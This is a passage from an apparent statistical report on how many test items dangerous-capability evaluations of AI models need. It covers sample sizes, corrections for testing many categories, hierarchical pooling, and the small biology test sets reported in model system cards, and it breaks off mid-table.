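Excluding a rate of 10% does not tell a developer how much more probable it has become that the model is safe. Kaur approaches this through the "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between an elevated rate and an acceptable one under a fixed testing budget. The strongest evidence of safety that a benchmark can produce is a clean result, meaning no successes at all. If the elevated rate is p and the acceptable rate is r × p, a clean result on n items multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by:

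[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

To cut the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, evaluators need:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)], or roughly −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) when p is small

Kaur sets r at 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. If the elevated rate is 1%, it takes 138 clean items to halve the odds that a category has the elevated rate, 458 to cut them to a tenth and 915 to cut them to a hundredth. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, each figure is about ten times larger.

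This is a stricter standard than the one-sided test. A clean result on 299 items excludes a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, but it shifts the odds toward 0.5% over 1% by a factor of only 4.5, because a model at 0.5% would often produce a success too. The number of items needed depends heavily on how far apart the two rates are. In the browser example, where a rate of 50% is dangerous and 20% is harmless, ten failures in a row shift the odds toward harmless by a factor of 110. That is enough for the regulator who needed a factor of 100, for whom six failures were too few.

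Evaluators can also use the formula to find the lowest rate a given budget can address. Kaur calculates that with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%. With 20 expert-written items, the threshold is about 7%. Below that rate, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

#### One failure against a clean sheet

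Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed harmful output. The two carry equal weight at a "crossing rate" of about:

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

With r at 0.5, the crossing rate is 0.13% for 520 prompts and about 12% for six items. If the elevated rate is below the crossing rate, evaluators expect no harmful outputs whichever rate is true, so a single harmful output is more informative than none. Above the crossing rate, seeing no harmful outputs is surprising enough to be the more informative result.

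In Kaur's main example, the elevated rate is 1% and a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model at 1% would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. A single harmful output is evidence of danger only when the elevated rate is below about twice the crossing rate. The crossing rate is irrelevant when the threshold depends on whether the model has the ability at all, because a reproduced success shows that it does, however many other results are clean.

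Improving elicitation often takes fewer resources than adding items. Kaur imagines a campaign by skilled testers that finds the capability 90% of the time when the model is dangerous and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds of danger fall ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 separate prompts when the rates to be distinguished are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the false-alarm rate were 85%, five campaigns that found nothing would reduce the odds less than that one. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts the testers try, because they choose each prompt based on the previous one.

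Both percentages are illustrations, and evaluators would have to estimate the real values. Kaur concedes that the false-alarm rate is especially hard to measure, since it requires a model known to be acceptable. The harm rates in the benchmark calculations are also assumptions. The formulas are useful for planning an evaluation, but their results depend on how accurate these rates are.

### Telling two models apart

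Developers often compare a new model with an earlier one that they have already judged acceptable. To detect a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂, using a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of success, each model needs approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing two models with rates of 20% and 50% requires 36 items per model, or roughly 45 with Fisher's exact test. Distinguishing rates of 20% and 30% requires 291 items per model. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so reducing the difference from 30 to 10 percentage points increases the number of items needed about eightfold.

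Rare outcomes are much harder to compare. Kaur finds that evaluators need 4,670 prompts per model to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, or 3,679 with a one-sided test. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, they would detect such a fall only 23% of the time. But if a model produced no harmful outputs on AdvBench, that would be enough to rule out a rate of 1%.

Giving both models the same items usually helps because differences in difficulty cancel out, but then only the items that one model solves and the other fails count. If two equally good models disagree on d items, the chance that all d favour the same model is 2 × 0.5^d. This is 6.3% for five items and 3.1% for six, so significance at the conventional 5% level requires at least six disagreements. A category with only six items could show a difference in this way only if one model solved all six and the other solved none.

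Roboticists also have few trials to work with, because people must set up and watch each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) proposes a sequential test for comparing two robot control policies when only 10 or 50 trials are feasible. Researchers using the test can decide after each result whether to continue, without the extra false positives that come from extending an ordinary test. AI evaluators could use the same approach for expensive tasks, although a handful of results is too few to detect a small difference under any stopping rule.

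### Measuring a rate to within a margin

Sometimes evaluators need an estimate of the rate itself, for example to track progress between models. For a 95% interval extending a chosen margin either side of the estimate, the usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

The required number of items is largest when p is 50%, so that is the safe value to assume when the rate is unknown. At that value, a margin of 20 percentage points requires about 24 items, ten points about 96, and five points about 384. With six items, the formula gives a margin of 40 points, although the normal approximation is poor for so few items. The approximation is reasonable at 100 items, where the exact interval for 50 successes runs from 39.8% to 60.2%.

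If the true rate is about 10%, the formula gives a sample size of only 35 items for a ten-point margin. The estimate would be of little use, because an interval from near zero to 20% covers both a model that almost never succeeds and one that succeeds a fifth of the time. For low rates, the one-sided test is a better way to choose a sample size than a fixed margin.

### Several categories at once

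The more categories an evaluation has, the more likely it is to clear a dangerous one by mistake. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 10% in each of ten categories, and each category has 29 items. The chance of seeing no successes in a given category is 4.7%, but the chance of seeing none in at least one of the ten is 38%.

Whether evaluators need to correct for this depends on what they want to say. If they want to name the categories that are clear, they do. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of categories, so each of ten tests must meet a 0.5% standard instead of 5%:

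n ≥ ln 0.005 / ln 0.9 = 50.3

Each category therefore needs 51 items, or 510 in all, compared with 290 without the correction. The chance of wrongly clearing even one category is then at most 5%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on the Simes test, which is less strict when many results agree. Hochberg's procedure, an extension of Simes, sorts the categories by the strength of their evidence and relaxes the standard as more of them do well. If all ten categories are clean, 29 items each are enough. If only one fails, the other nine need 36 each. Evaluators can't know beforehand how many will be clean, so 51 is still the safe number to plan for.

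If the only claim is that all ten categories are below the limit, no correction is necessary. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) gives the argument, known as the intersection-union test. Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. A buyer who tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test has at most a 5% chance of accepting a bad one. A fabric that falls short on some property must pass the test for that property to be accepted, which happens at most 5% of the time, and adding more tests can only make acceptance harder.

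Evaluators cannot relax the individual tests, even though a model that is dangerous in all ten categories would almost never pass all of them. Berger shows that the worst case is a product that only just fails one standard and easily meets the rest. For AI models, this is a model with one narrow dangerous skill, which category testing is supposed to catch. Such a model would almost certainly pass the other nine tests, so its chance of passing all ten is close to its chance of passing the one that matters.

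Drug regulators use the same logic. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, companies do not have to adjust for multiple testing when a drug must show an effect on all of several outcomes, but they are more likely to miss a real benefit. If an effect on any one outcome would be enough, the FDA expects a plan for controlling false positives.

#### The price of clearing every category

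The intersection-union test rarely passes a model whose true rates are far below the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and a model's true rate is 1% in every category. The model has a 75% chance of passing each 29-item test, which allows no successes. To pass all ten tests, it must fail all 290 items, which happens only about 5% of the time. A developer using this rule would report insufficient evidence the other 95% or so of the time.

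Using more items per category and allowing a few successes solves most of the problem. With 61 items per category and up to two successes allowed, the same model passes all ten tests 79% of the time. With 76 items and up to three successes, it passes 93% of the time. The risk of clearing a model that is over the limit in one category stays below 5% in both cases, but the total number of items rises from 290 to 610 or 760.

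Evaluators also can't reduce the number of tests much by looking only for the most dangerous category. Wu and colleagues prove that, if the categories have nothing in common, the number of tests needed to estimate every rate to a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. Estimating only the worst rate is no easier, because any category might be the worst. Measuring ten rates to within ten percentage points takes about 960 items in total if each interval has 95% confidence, and about 1,970 if all ten intervals must be correct together 95% of the time.

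Categories can need fewer items when they overlap, because evaluators can draw tasks from a shared pool and reweight the results for each category. The sample size then depends mainly on how much the categories differ. For example, several related categories might share a pool of general web exploits. Sharing tasks would not help with browser escapes if no other category contains similar ones.

### Minimum sizes in official statistics and medicine

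*National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out the main US health statistics agency's rules for when a group is too small to report. A percentage must be based on at least 30 people, and the effective sample size must be at least 30 when the survey design produces correlated answers. The agency also calculates an exact 95% confidence interval and suppresses the estimate if the interval is 30 percentage points wide or more. If the interval is between 5 and 30 points wide, the agency suppresses the estimate when the width is more than 1.3 times the estimate itself.

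Thirty is therefore a minimum, and many results based on 30 observations would still fail. Fifteen successes in 30 items give an interval 37 points wide. Three successes give an interval from 2% to 27%, more than twice as wide as the 10% estimate. With exactly 30 independent items, only scores from 25 to 29 would pass automatically. An estimate based on 25 successes in 50 items would be just precise enough.

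The agency sends results of 0% or 100% to a reviewer. Parker and colleagues explain that complete absence can be important information, for example about a rare disease, but that someone should check both the estimate and its interval. This is also a good rule when a model fails every item in a dangerous category, because the cause might be a broken tool or a refusal rather than a lack of capability.

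Suppression works poorly for dangerous capability evaluations. A health agency can combine several years of data or leave a cell blank, but a developer must soon decide whether to release a model. If the model solved five of six browser escapes, hiding the result because six is less than 30 would remove the table's most important line. As an exception, Parker and colleagues allow individually reviewed reports to print an unreliable estimate with a justification and a footnote, and AI developers should do this by default.

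Education separates reporting results from acting on them more clearly. US states must set a minimum number of students before a subgroup's results count in judging a school. All4Ed's *N Size in ESSA State Plans* (2018) lists that minimum for each state, along with the minimum for publishing results. New York required 30 students for judging a school and 5 for publishing, California required 30 and 11, and Texas required 25 for both. These minimums exist partly to protect students' privacy, which isn't a concern with test items, so evaluators could publish results for every category regardless of size and still require a larger sample before ruling a capability out.

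The US national school assessment reports results for a group only if at least 62 students took part, according to NCES's *Minimum School and Student Sample Sizes for Reporting Group Results*. The minimum is 62 because that many students are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation between the group and the whole population. About 31 would be enough if the students were independent, but the assessment doubles that number because students from the same area tend to have similar scores. The students must also come from at least five sampling areas. An equivalent rule for AI evaluations would require both a minimum number of items and several sources for them, such as different software projects or experts.

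Medicine relies less on minimum group sizes. *Statistics in Medicine — Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials* (Wang, Lagakos and colleagues, 2007) observes that researchers often analyse subgroups to get as much information as they can from expensive trials. The main danger is that they examine many subgroups and report only the striking results. The usual safeguards are to choose the subgroups before seeing the data, disclose how many were examined, and test whether the treatment effect really differs between them. AI evaluators can adopt all three with almost no extra work. They should be more cautious than medical researchers about dismissing unplanned findings, because they can check a surprising success in a dangerous category by running the model again.

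### The minimums and what they cost

The table brings the main figures together. Except where it says otherwise, it uses 95% confidence and independent items with one attempt each.

| Claim | Minimum number of items | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is present | 1 | The model solves it and a reviewer confirms the success |
| An existing capability will probably show itself | 29 at a true rate of 10%; 299 at 1% | 95% chance of at least one success |
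| The true rate is below a limit | 14 for 20%; 29 for 10%; 59 for 5%; 299 for 1% | No successes |
| The rate is below 10%, with room for occasional successes | 61 | At most two successes; a model at 2% passes 88% of the time |
| The odds of danger have fallen a hundredfold | 10 for 50% against 20%; 915 for 1% against 0.5% | No successes; only these two rates are possible |
| Two models differ | 36 each for 20% against 50%; 291 each for 20% against 30% | Separate items; 80% chance of detection |
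| Two models differ on shared items | 6 on which they disagree | All six favour the same model |
| The rate is known to within ten points | 96 | True rate near 50% |
| All ten categories are below 10% | 29 each, 290 in total | No successes in any category |
| Particular categories among ten are below 10% | 51 each, 510 in total | No successes in the named categories; Bonferroni correction |

Categories stay small because items take a long time to write. Suppose a specialist needs two working days to write an item, have a colleague check it and confirm that the grading works. The 29 items for a 10% limit then take 58 days, and ten such categories take 580, or more than two and a half years of one person's work. A 1% limit would take 598 days for a single category. The time per item varies widely, and a multiple-choice question is far quicker to write than a working exploit, but the ratios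 between these totals stay the same.

Designers can save time by writing a few original items and making variants of each. If a variant takes a tenth as long to write as an original, a set of ten related items takes under four days instead of 20. But variants carry less information than separate items, so evaluators need more items in total. Under a beta-binomial model, excluding a 10% success rate requires five sets with no successes if the correlation between variants is 0.1, and ten sets if it is 0.5. Writing five sets (50 items) takes 19 days, and writing ten sets (100 items) takes 38. Both take less time than writing 29 separate items, but the five-set design relies on only five original ideas about what a dangerous task looks like.

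## Borrowing evidence from other categories

Statisticians usually handle small categories by analysing all the categories together, so that results from the large ones help estimate the results for the small ones. Cancer researchers do this in basket trials, which test one drug on several types of tumour, some with only a few patients.

The crudest method is complete pooling, which treats all items as one category, as an overall pass rate does. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* warns that when tumour types respond differently, complete pooling gives biased estimates dominated by the types with the most patients. Analysing each category alone avoids this bias but gives imprecise estimates for small categories. Partial pooling is a compromise that relies mostly on a category's own results when it has many items, and mostly on the overall average when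 it has few.

### How partial pooling works

Evaluators can pool partially with a hierarchical logistic model, also called a mixed-effects model. For one attempt by an AI model at one item, it has the form:

log-odds of success = model's general ability + category effect + model's aptitude for the category − item's difficulty

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is −1.4 for 20%, 0 for 50% and 1.6 for 83%. The category effect is the same for every AI model and is high when the category is easy for all of them. The aptitude is specific to one model in one category, so it would include Model B's skill at browser escapes. A version without the aptitude term could not represent that skill.

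The analysis is hierarchical because it assumes the aptitudes come from a shared distribution, usually normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If σ is zero, no model has any special aptitudes, and if σ is very large, the estimates for each category depend almost entirely on that category's own results.

The arithmetic is easier to follow for one model, with a beta distribution in place of the normal. Suppose the model's true pass rates across categories have a known average and a known standard deviation, or spread. For a category with n items:

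pooled estimate = (n × category's own pass rate + κ × average) / (n + κ)

κ = average × (1 − average) / spread² − 1

The average therefore counts as much as κ extra items would. Model B solved five of its six browser tasks, and its overall pass rate was 20%. With that as the average, the result depends heavily on the spread:

| Assumed spread between categories | Items the average is worth (κ) | Pooled estimate for five of six | Probability that the true rate is above 50% |
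|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 63 | 26% | Under 0.01% |
| 10 points | 15 | 38% | 13% |
| 20 points | 3 | 62% | 78% |
| No pooling, uniform prior | – | 75% | 94% |

If a true rate of 50% is dangerous, the same six results can look almost harmless or quite alarming.

### Estimating the spread

Evaluators can try to estimate the spread of true pass rates across categories from the observed rates, but those also vary by chance. Suppose the other 194 tasks form nine equal categories. If the true rate were 20% in all nine, the standard deviation of the observed rates would usually be between about 4.5 and 13 percentage points. If the true rates had a standard deviation of ten points, the observed figure would usually be between about 7 and 19. An observed standard deviation of ten points would fit either case.

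*Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* (Zhou and Ji, 2024) describes the same difficulty in medicine. Trials usually have too few groups to estimate the spread between them accurately. An estimate that is too high loses the benefit of pooling, and one that is too low leads to excessive borrowing and more false conclusions.

Having more groups helps, but κ can still be very uncertain. A tutorial for Stan, a statistical programming language, uses the first 45 at-bats of each of 18 baseball players, which is more data than many dangerous capability evaluations have. Even so, its 80% interval for κ runs from about 25 to 225. If κ were that uncertain for Model B, the pooled estimate could range from 22% to 32%.

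The estimates also depend on the shape of the distribution. Roberto Clemente, the best hitter in the tutorial's data, got a hit in 40% of those at-bats. Partial pooling reduced the estimate to 32% with a beta distribution and to 29% with a normal distribution on the log-odds. Clemente then hit 35% over the rest of the season, so the beta estimate was closer than the raw figure, but the normal estimate was too low by about as much as the raw figure was too high.

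A prior that assumes a very wide spread has the opposite effect. *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses*, a guide to the trialr statistics package, analyses 21 patients in ten subtypes of sarcoma. All five patients in one subtype responded to the drug. The prior for the average was centred on 20%, but the assumed spread was so wide that the estimate for this subtype was still 92%. For three subtypes with no patients, the intervals ran from nearly 0 to nearly 100%.

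### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

NIST, the US standards agency, published a report on these methods, AI 800-3, in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) evaluated 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge).

NIST's *New Report* summarizes work that distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. A release decision depends on generalized accuracy. According to the report, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

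The mixed models hardly changed the accuracy estimates but reduced their uncertainty. On GPQA-Diamond, simple averages gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy. Using repeated trials of each question narrowed them, and the mixed models narrowed them further. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the questions, and the comparison covered whole benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the method works for a category of six items.

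The mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency across attempts at the same question. The AI models tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the validity questions, results on the penguin problems varied more between problems but less between attempts at the same problem, so repeated attempts are less informative for the penguin problems.

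Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has developed a Bayesian framework for the same purpose. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) group repeated attempts within items, items within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. UK AISI's shorter account, also called *HiBayES*, says that a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars to run and that the framework could reduce the amount of data evaluators need.

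In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over items would be about 78%, because most items test reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall estimate midway between the two domains, so it doesn't depend on how many items each domain has.

Luettgau and colleagues say such models remain stable with fewer than 20 data points in a group, but their examples do not test this for a dangerous capability category with fewer than 20 distinct items. The smallest subdomain in their question-and-answer data has 257 items, and the data points in their low-data example are repeated attempts, ten at each of 165 tasks.

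Their default assumptions would also fit a rare category poorly. The coding and reasoning example uses a prior that gives σ a 95% probability of being below about 0.2, but it has more than a thousand items per domain, which easily outweighed the prior. In a category with six items, if σ were 0.2, five successes would raise an estimate of 20% by less than three percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it, which matters far more with so few items.

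They also propose calling two models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is unsafe for small categories, because their intervals are wide enough to contain those of very different models. By this rule, a model with one success in six would be equivalent both to a model known to score about 20% and to one known to score about 40%.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, is closely related to these statistical models. In its simplest form, the log-odds that an AI model solves an item equal the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that this is better than ranking items by how many models fail them, because the number of failures also depends on how capable those models are.

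*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used this method to rate a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI estimated overall ability from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and estimated cyber ability separately. It also used the method to estimate another model's score on a hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks. Anthropic's capability index also combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

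Such methods can save a great deal of testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and reports that 1 to 3% of the questions were enough to predict model performance.

But a single ability score hides a narrow skill just as an overall pass rate does. Models A and B each solved 40 of the same 200 tasks, so the simplest version would give them the same ability score. More complex versions also estimate how sharply each item separates strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can then receive different ability scores. This may not help with a rare skill, because items unrelated to general ability separate models poorly and so count for less.

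Evaluators can learn more from results that the ability score doesn't explain. For example, a model expected to solve 20% of the browser tasks has a 0.16% chance of solving at least five of the six. If it does, the result deserves investigation, even after allowing for ten such categories.

Estimating difficulty requires results from many models with a range of abilities. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that querying one model repeatedly does not add independent test-takers. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed. Difficulty is especially hard to estimate for new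 dangerous tasks. If every earlier model failed all six browser tasks, evaluators would know that the tasks were hard but could not estimate how hard.

### Shrinking the outlier

Partial pooling pulls estimates for unusual categories towards the average, but those are the categories a safety evaluator is looking for. With a 20% average and a ten-point spread, a model that solves all six items in a category gets a pooled estimate of only 43%. It would have to solve nine out of nine to reach 50%.

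Some scepticism about outliers is justified. If an evaluation had ten categories of six items, and the true success rate were a harmless 20% in every category, the chance of three or more successes in at least one category would be 65%. Pooling reduces the risk of mistaking such a result for a high true rate. When its assumptions hold, it also gives more accurate estimates on average across the categories.

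For dangerous capabilities, though, the average error is the wrong thing to minimise, since underestimating one dangerous category can be much worse than overestimating several harmless ones. Zhou and Ji also explain that pooling treats the groups in a drug trial as exchangeable, which is reasonable when nobody has prior reason to think the drug works better in some of them. That assumption is doubtful for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators often create a separate category for browser escapes because they have reason to think it is different.

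Pooling can also clear a category on very little evidence. Suppose results in other categories suggest that true pass rates average 4%, with a spread of four percentage points. If a model then fails all six items in a new category, the pooled analysis gives a 95% probability that its true rate there is below 10%. Without pooling, the one-sided test needed 29 failures to exclude a 10% rate, so the other categories in effect supply 23 of them. If the model has a narrow skill in the new category, those borrowed failures are irrelevant, and the six observed failures exclude only rates above 39%.

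Evaluators can reduce excessive borrowing by using a distribution with heavier tails, as Zhou and Ji recommend, which makes extreme categories less surprising. For example, they could allow a 10% chance that a category is unrelated to the others, in which case every pass rate is equally likely, and otherwise assume the ten-point spread. Five successes in six are 22 times as probable if the category is unrelated, which raises the probability that it is unrelated from 10% to 71%. The pooled estimate then rises from 38% to 64%, while a category with one success in six stays close to the average, at 19%. The result still depends on the evaluators' advance judgement of that chance, since allowing 1% instead of 10% would give an estimate of 45% for five successes.

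Evaluators can also limit pooling to related categories. Browser escapes have more in common with other attacks on memory errors than with password guessing. If Model B averaged 50% across those related attacks, with a spread of 15 points, its pooled estimate for browser escapes would be 62%. However, the spread is even harder to estimate from a smaller group of categories. Evaluators should also choose the groups before they see the results.

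Developers should always publish the pooled and unpooled figures together. For Model B, they would report five successes in six, an exact interval from 36% to 99.6%, and pooled estimates of 38% and 62% for assumed spreads of ten and 20 points. Readers can then see how much of the reassurance comes from the assumptions. A developer should not rule out a dangerous capability in a category based on the pooled figure alone.

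The pooled figure is most useful for deciding where to write more items. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests running more attempts until the intervals are narrow enough. Evaluators could apply the same rule to new items, starting with categories where the verdict depends on the assumed spread. Suppose they write 24 more browser tasks. If Model B keeps succeeding at about its early rate and finishes with 25 successes in 30, the pooled estimates for spreads of 10 and 20 points will be 62% and 78%, both above the dangerous level. If the early successes were mostly luck and it finishes with 10, the estimates will be 29% and 32%.

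## Biology: the items behind published conclusions

Biology has some of the largest question sets in dangerous capability evaluation and some of the smallest task sets. The question sets test knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, and on at least one prominent test the best models now far outscore human experts. It is less clear whether a model can replace a rare specialist, and developers test that with very few tasks, sometimes only one.

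### Question sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice set from 2024, has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cyber security. The biology questions are enough to measure a pass rate to within three percentage points. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will get about 25% right. To show that a model lacks the knowledge tested, evaluators therefore have to show that it scores near 25%. The questions deliberately leave out hazardous detail, so a high score shows only that a model knows the surrounding science.

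LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse published in the same year, tests practical skills for biology research. Its 2,457 questions fall into eight subsets of very different sizes.

| LAB-Bench subset | Questions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 750 | 31% |
| DbQA (biological databases) | 650 | 26% |
| TableQA (tables in papers) | 305 | 12% |
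| LitQA2 (findings in the literature) | 248 | 10% |
| FigQA (figures in papers) | 226 | 9% |
| ProtocolQA (faults in laboratory protocols) | 135 | 5% |
| SuppQA (supplementary material) | 102 | 4% |
| Cloning Scenarios (multi-step planning) | 41 | 2% |

Answering all of the Cloning Scenarios correctly instead of none would raise a model's overall LAB-Bench score by less than two points. If a model answered 20 of the 41 correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval for that subset would be about 33% to 65%. FutureHouse withheld about a fifth of the questions to check later whether models had seen the rest in training, so only 33 Cloning Scenarios are public. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included LAB-Bench as one of ten kinds of biological test, and Google has reported results on WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench.

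OpenAI removed the answer options from the 108 public ProtocolQA questions, so that a model has to write its own answer. The questions come from LAB-Bench, so results on them are not independent of LAB-Bench results. OpenAI's own set, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions, three on each of 52 protocols that scientists had used in the laboratory. A model that misunderstands a protocol will probably get all three wrong, which makes the effective sample size smaller than 156. If the intraclass correlation within protocols is 0.3, the effective sample size is 156/(1 + 2 × 0.3), or about 98. Another OpenAI set covers tacit knowledge, which experienced scientists have but rarely write down. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes these questions but does not give their number.

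The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks scores on the test, each question presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The number of questions depends on the version. The 2025 paper that introduced the test describes 322, and OpenAI has used 350 virology questions from SecureBio. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from Reflection AI, reports 279 questions, with explicitly hazardous material excluded, and 172 of them need an image.

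Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on VCT, while experts averaged 22.1%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. With 279 independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about six points either way, so there is little doubt that the model does better than the experts did.

The same margin is too wide to rank recent models. Anthropic had just updated its version of the test to suit newer models. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%. On the new one, their order reversed, with Opus 5 at 55% and Mythos 5 at 59%. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for the capability it is testing, and the size of the margin supports that view.

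The card gives one VCT score per model, with no breakdown by topic. If 20 of the questions concerned one technique and a model answered 12 correctly, the exact interval for that technique would run from 36% to 81%.

### The automated tests of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution, so the harder judgement is whether a model reaches CB-2.

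Two of the CB-1 tests have far fewer items than VCT. The long-form virology test has only two tasks, in which the model works as an agent and designs the process of acquiring a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

The sampling unit here is the task, so the cell size is two. The two scores average 0.84 and differ by 0.06, so the usual 95% interval for the mean runs from 0.46 to well above the maximum possible score of 1. Evaluators could instead count the tasks on which the model passed the mark. It passed both, which gives a one-sided lower bound of 22% on the share of such tasks that it would pass.

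The first of the two scores is also only 0.01 above the mark. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 0.81 and 0.94 for that model. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 generally more capable than its predecessors, yet it did no better on one task and 0.07 worse on the other. Mythos 5.1 may be worse at that task, or the difference may come from chance or from the version tested. Anthropic took several of the CB-1 scores from an earlier snapshot without safety training, because refusals lowered the final model's results. The card omits the number of attempts at each task, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is noise.

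#### One pathogen out of ten

The other small CB-1 test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus while evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It covers ten pathogens, and a program scores each design on five criteria. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen.

The sampling unit is the pathogen, so the sample size is ten. There are five criteria for each pathogen, but the 50 combinations are not separate items because a design has to meet all five criteria to count. One success in ten gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45%, which is consistent with a model that almost never succeeds and with one that succeeds nearly half the time.

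Anthropic's thresholds for this test are hard to reach. Even the "low concern" level requires a model to meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens by at least one method. With one attempt at each pathogen and independent results, a model with a true success rate of 90% would reach that level only 35% of the time. A model would need a true rate of about 99.5% to have a 95% chance of reaching it. A test of whether a capability is present should not require success on all ten pathogens, since an attacker needs only one.

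Anthropic doubts that the grading is reliable, because the scoring program may reject some workable approaches and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus. It therefore intends to drop the test from future cards. With reliable grading, a single success would show that the model can do the task, so until Anthropic has a replacement, an expert review of the one successful design would be more informative than the interval.

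#### One RNA task, eight attempts

Anthropic's two automated CB-2 tests come from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In the first, the model receives a set of RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US labour market for machine learning in biology.

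Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. It performed above the 75th percentile of the human participants, Anthropic's first mark, on both parts of the task, and above the 90th percentile on prediction. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top performers in that labour market on problems of this kind.

The comparison with people is fairly strong for this one problem, although some details are weaker than they look. One of the model's eight attempts beat the best human participant at prediction. If the model's attempts and the people's came from the same distribution, the model would have the best of the 65 results 12% of the time (8 in 65). The chart in the card also leaves out attempts that scored below the median human, so readers cannot see the full spread of the eight results.

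A conclusion about "problems of this kind" has a sample size of one, because only one problem was tested. The eight attempts and the 57 people don't show how the model would compare with experts on a different molecule or measurement. In a second condition, the model received eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts and up to 24 hours of tool use. It improved on every measure, but this condition used the same problem.

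#### Why 1,000 sequences are one task

The second CB-2 test concerns the protein shell of a harmless virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. The model receives 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell and estimates the probability that each will assemble correctly. Dyno compares the estimates with laboratory results and calculates the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen working variant above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 0.5. Anthropic's baseline is the score of ESM-2, an AI model trained on protein sequences, used without refinement. Mythos 5.1 beat this baseline without access to any such model or to extra training data.

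What counts as an item depends on the claim. If the claim is that Mythos 5.1 can rank variants of this shell, each of the 1,000 variants is an item. If half the variants assemble and the AUROC is 0.75, the estimate is precise, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.03.

Anthropic uses the test as an early indicator of the broader ability to predict the properties of new viral shells. For that claim, each prediction problem is an item, and the test contains only one because all 1,000 variants share the same virus, type of change and laboratory measurement. The model also develops one method per attempt and applies it to every variant, so a method that happens to suit this shell will improve nearly all the predictions at once.

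Suppose the model's AUROC varies between comparable problems with a standard deviation of 0.1. The margins for its average across all such problems would then be:

| Design | Sequences in total | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
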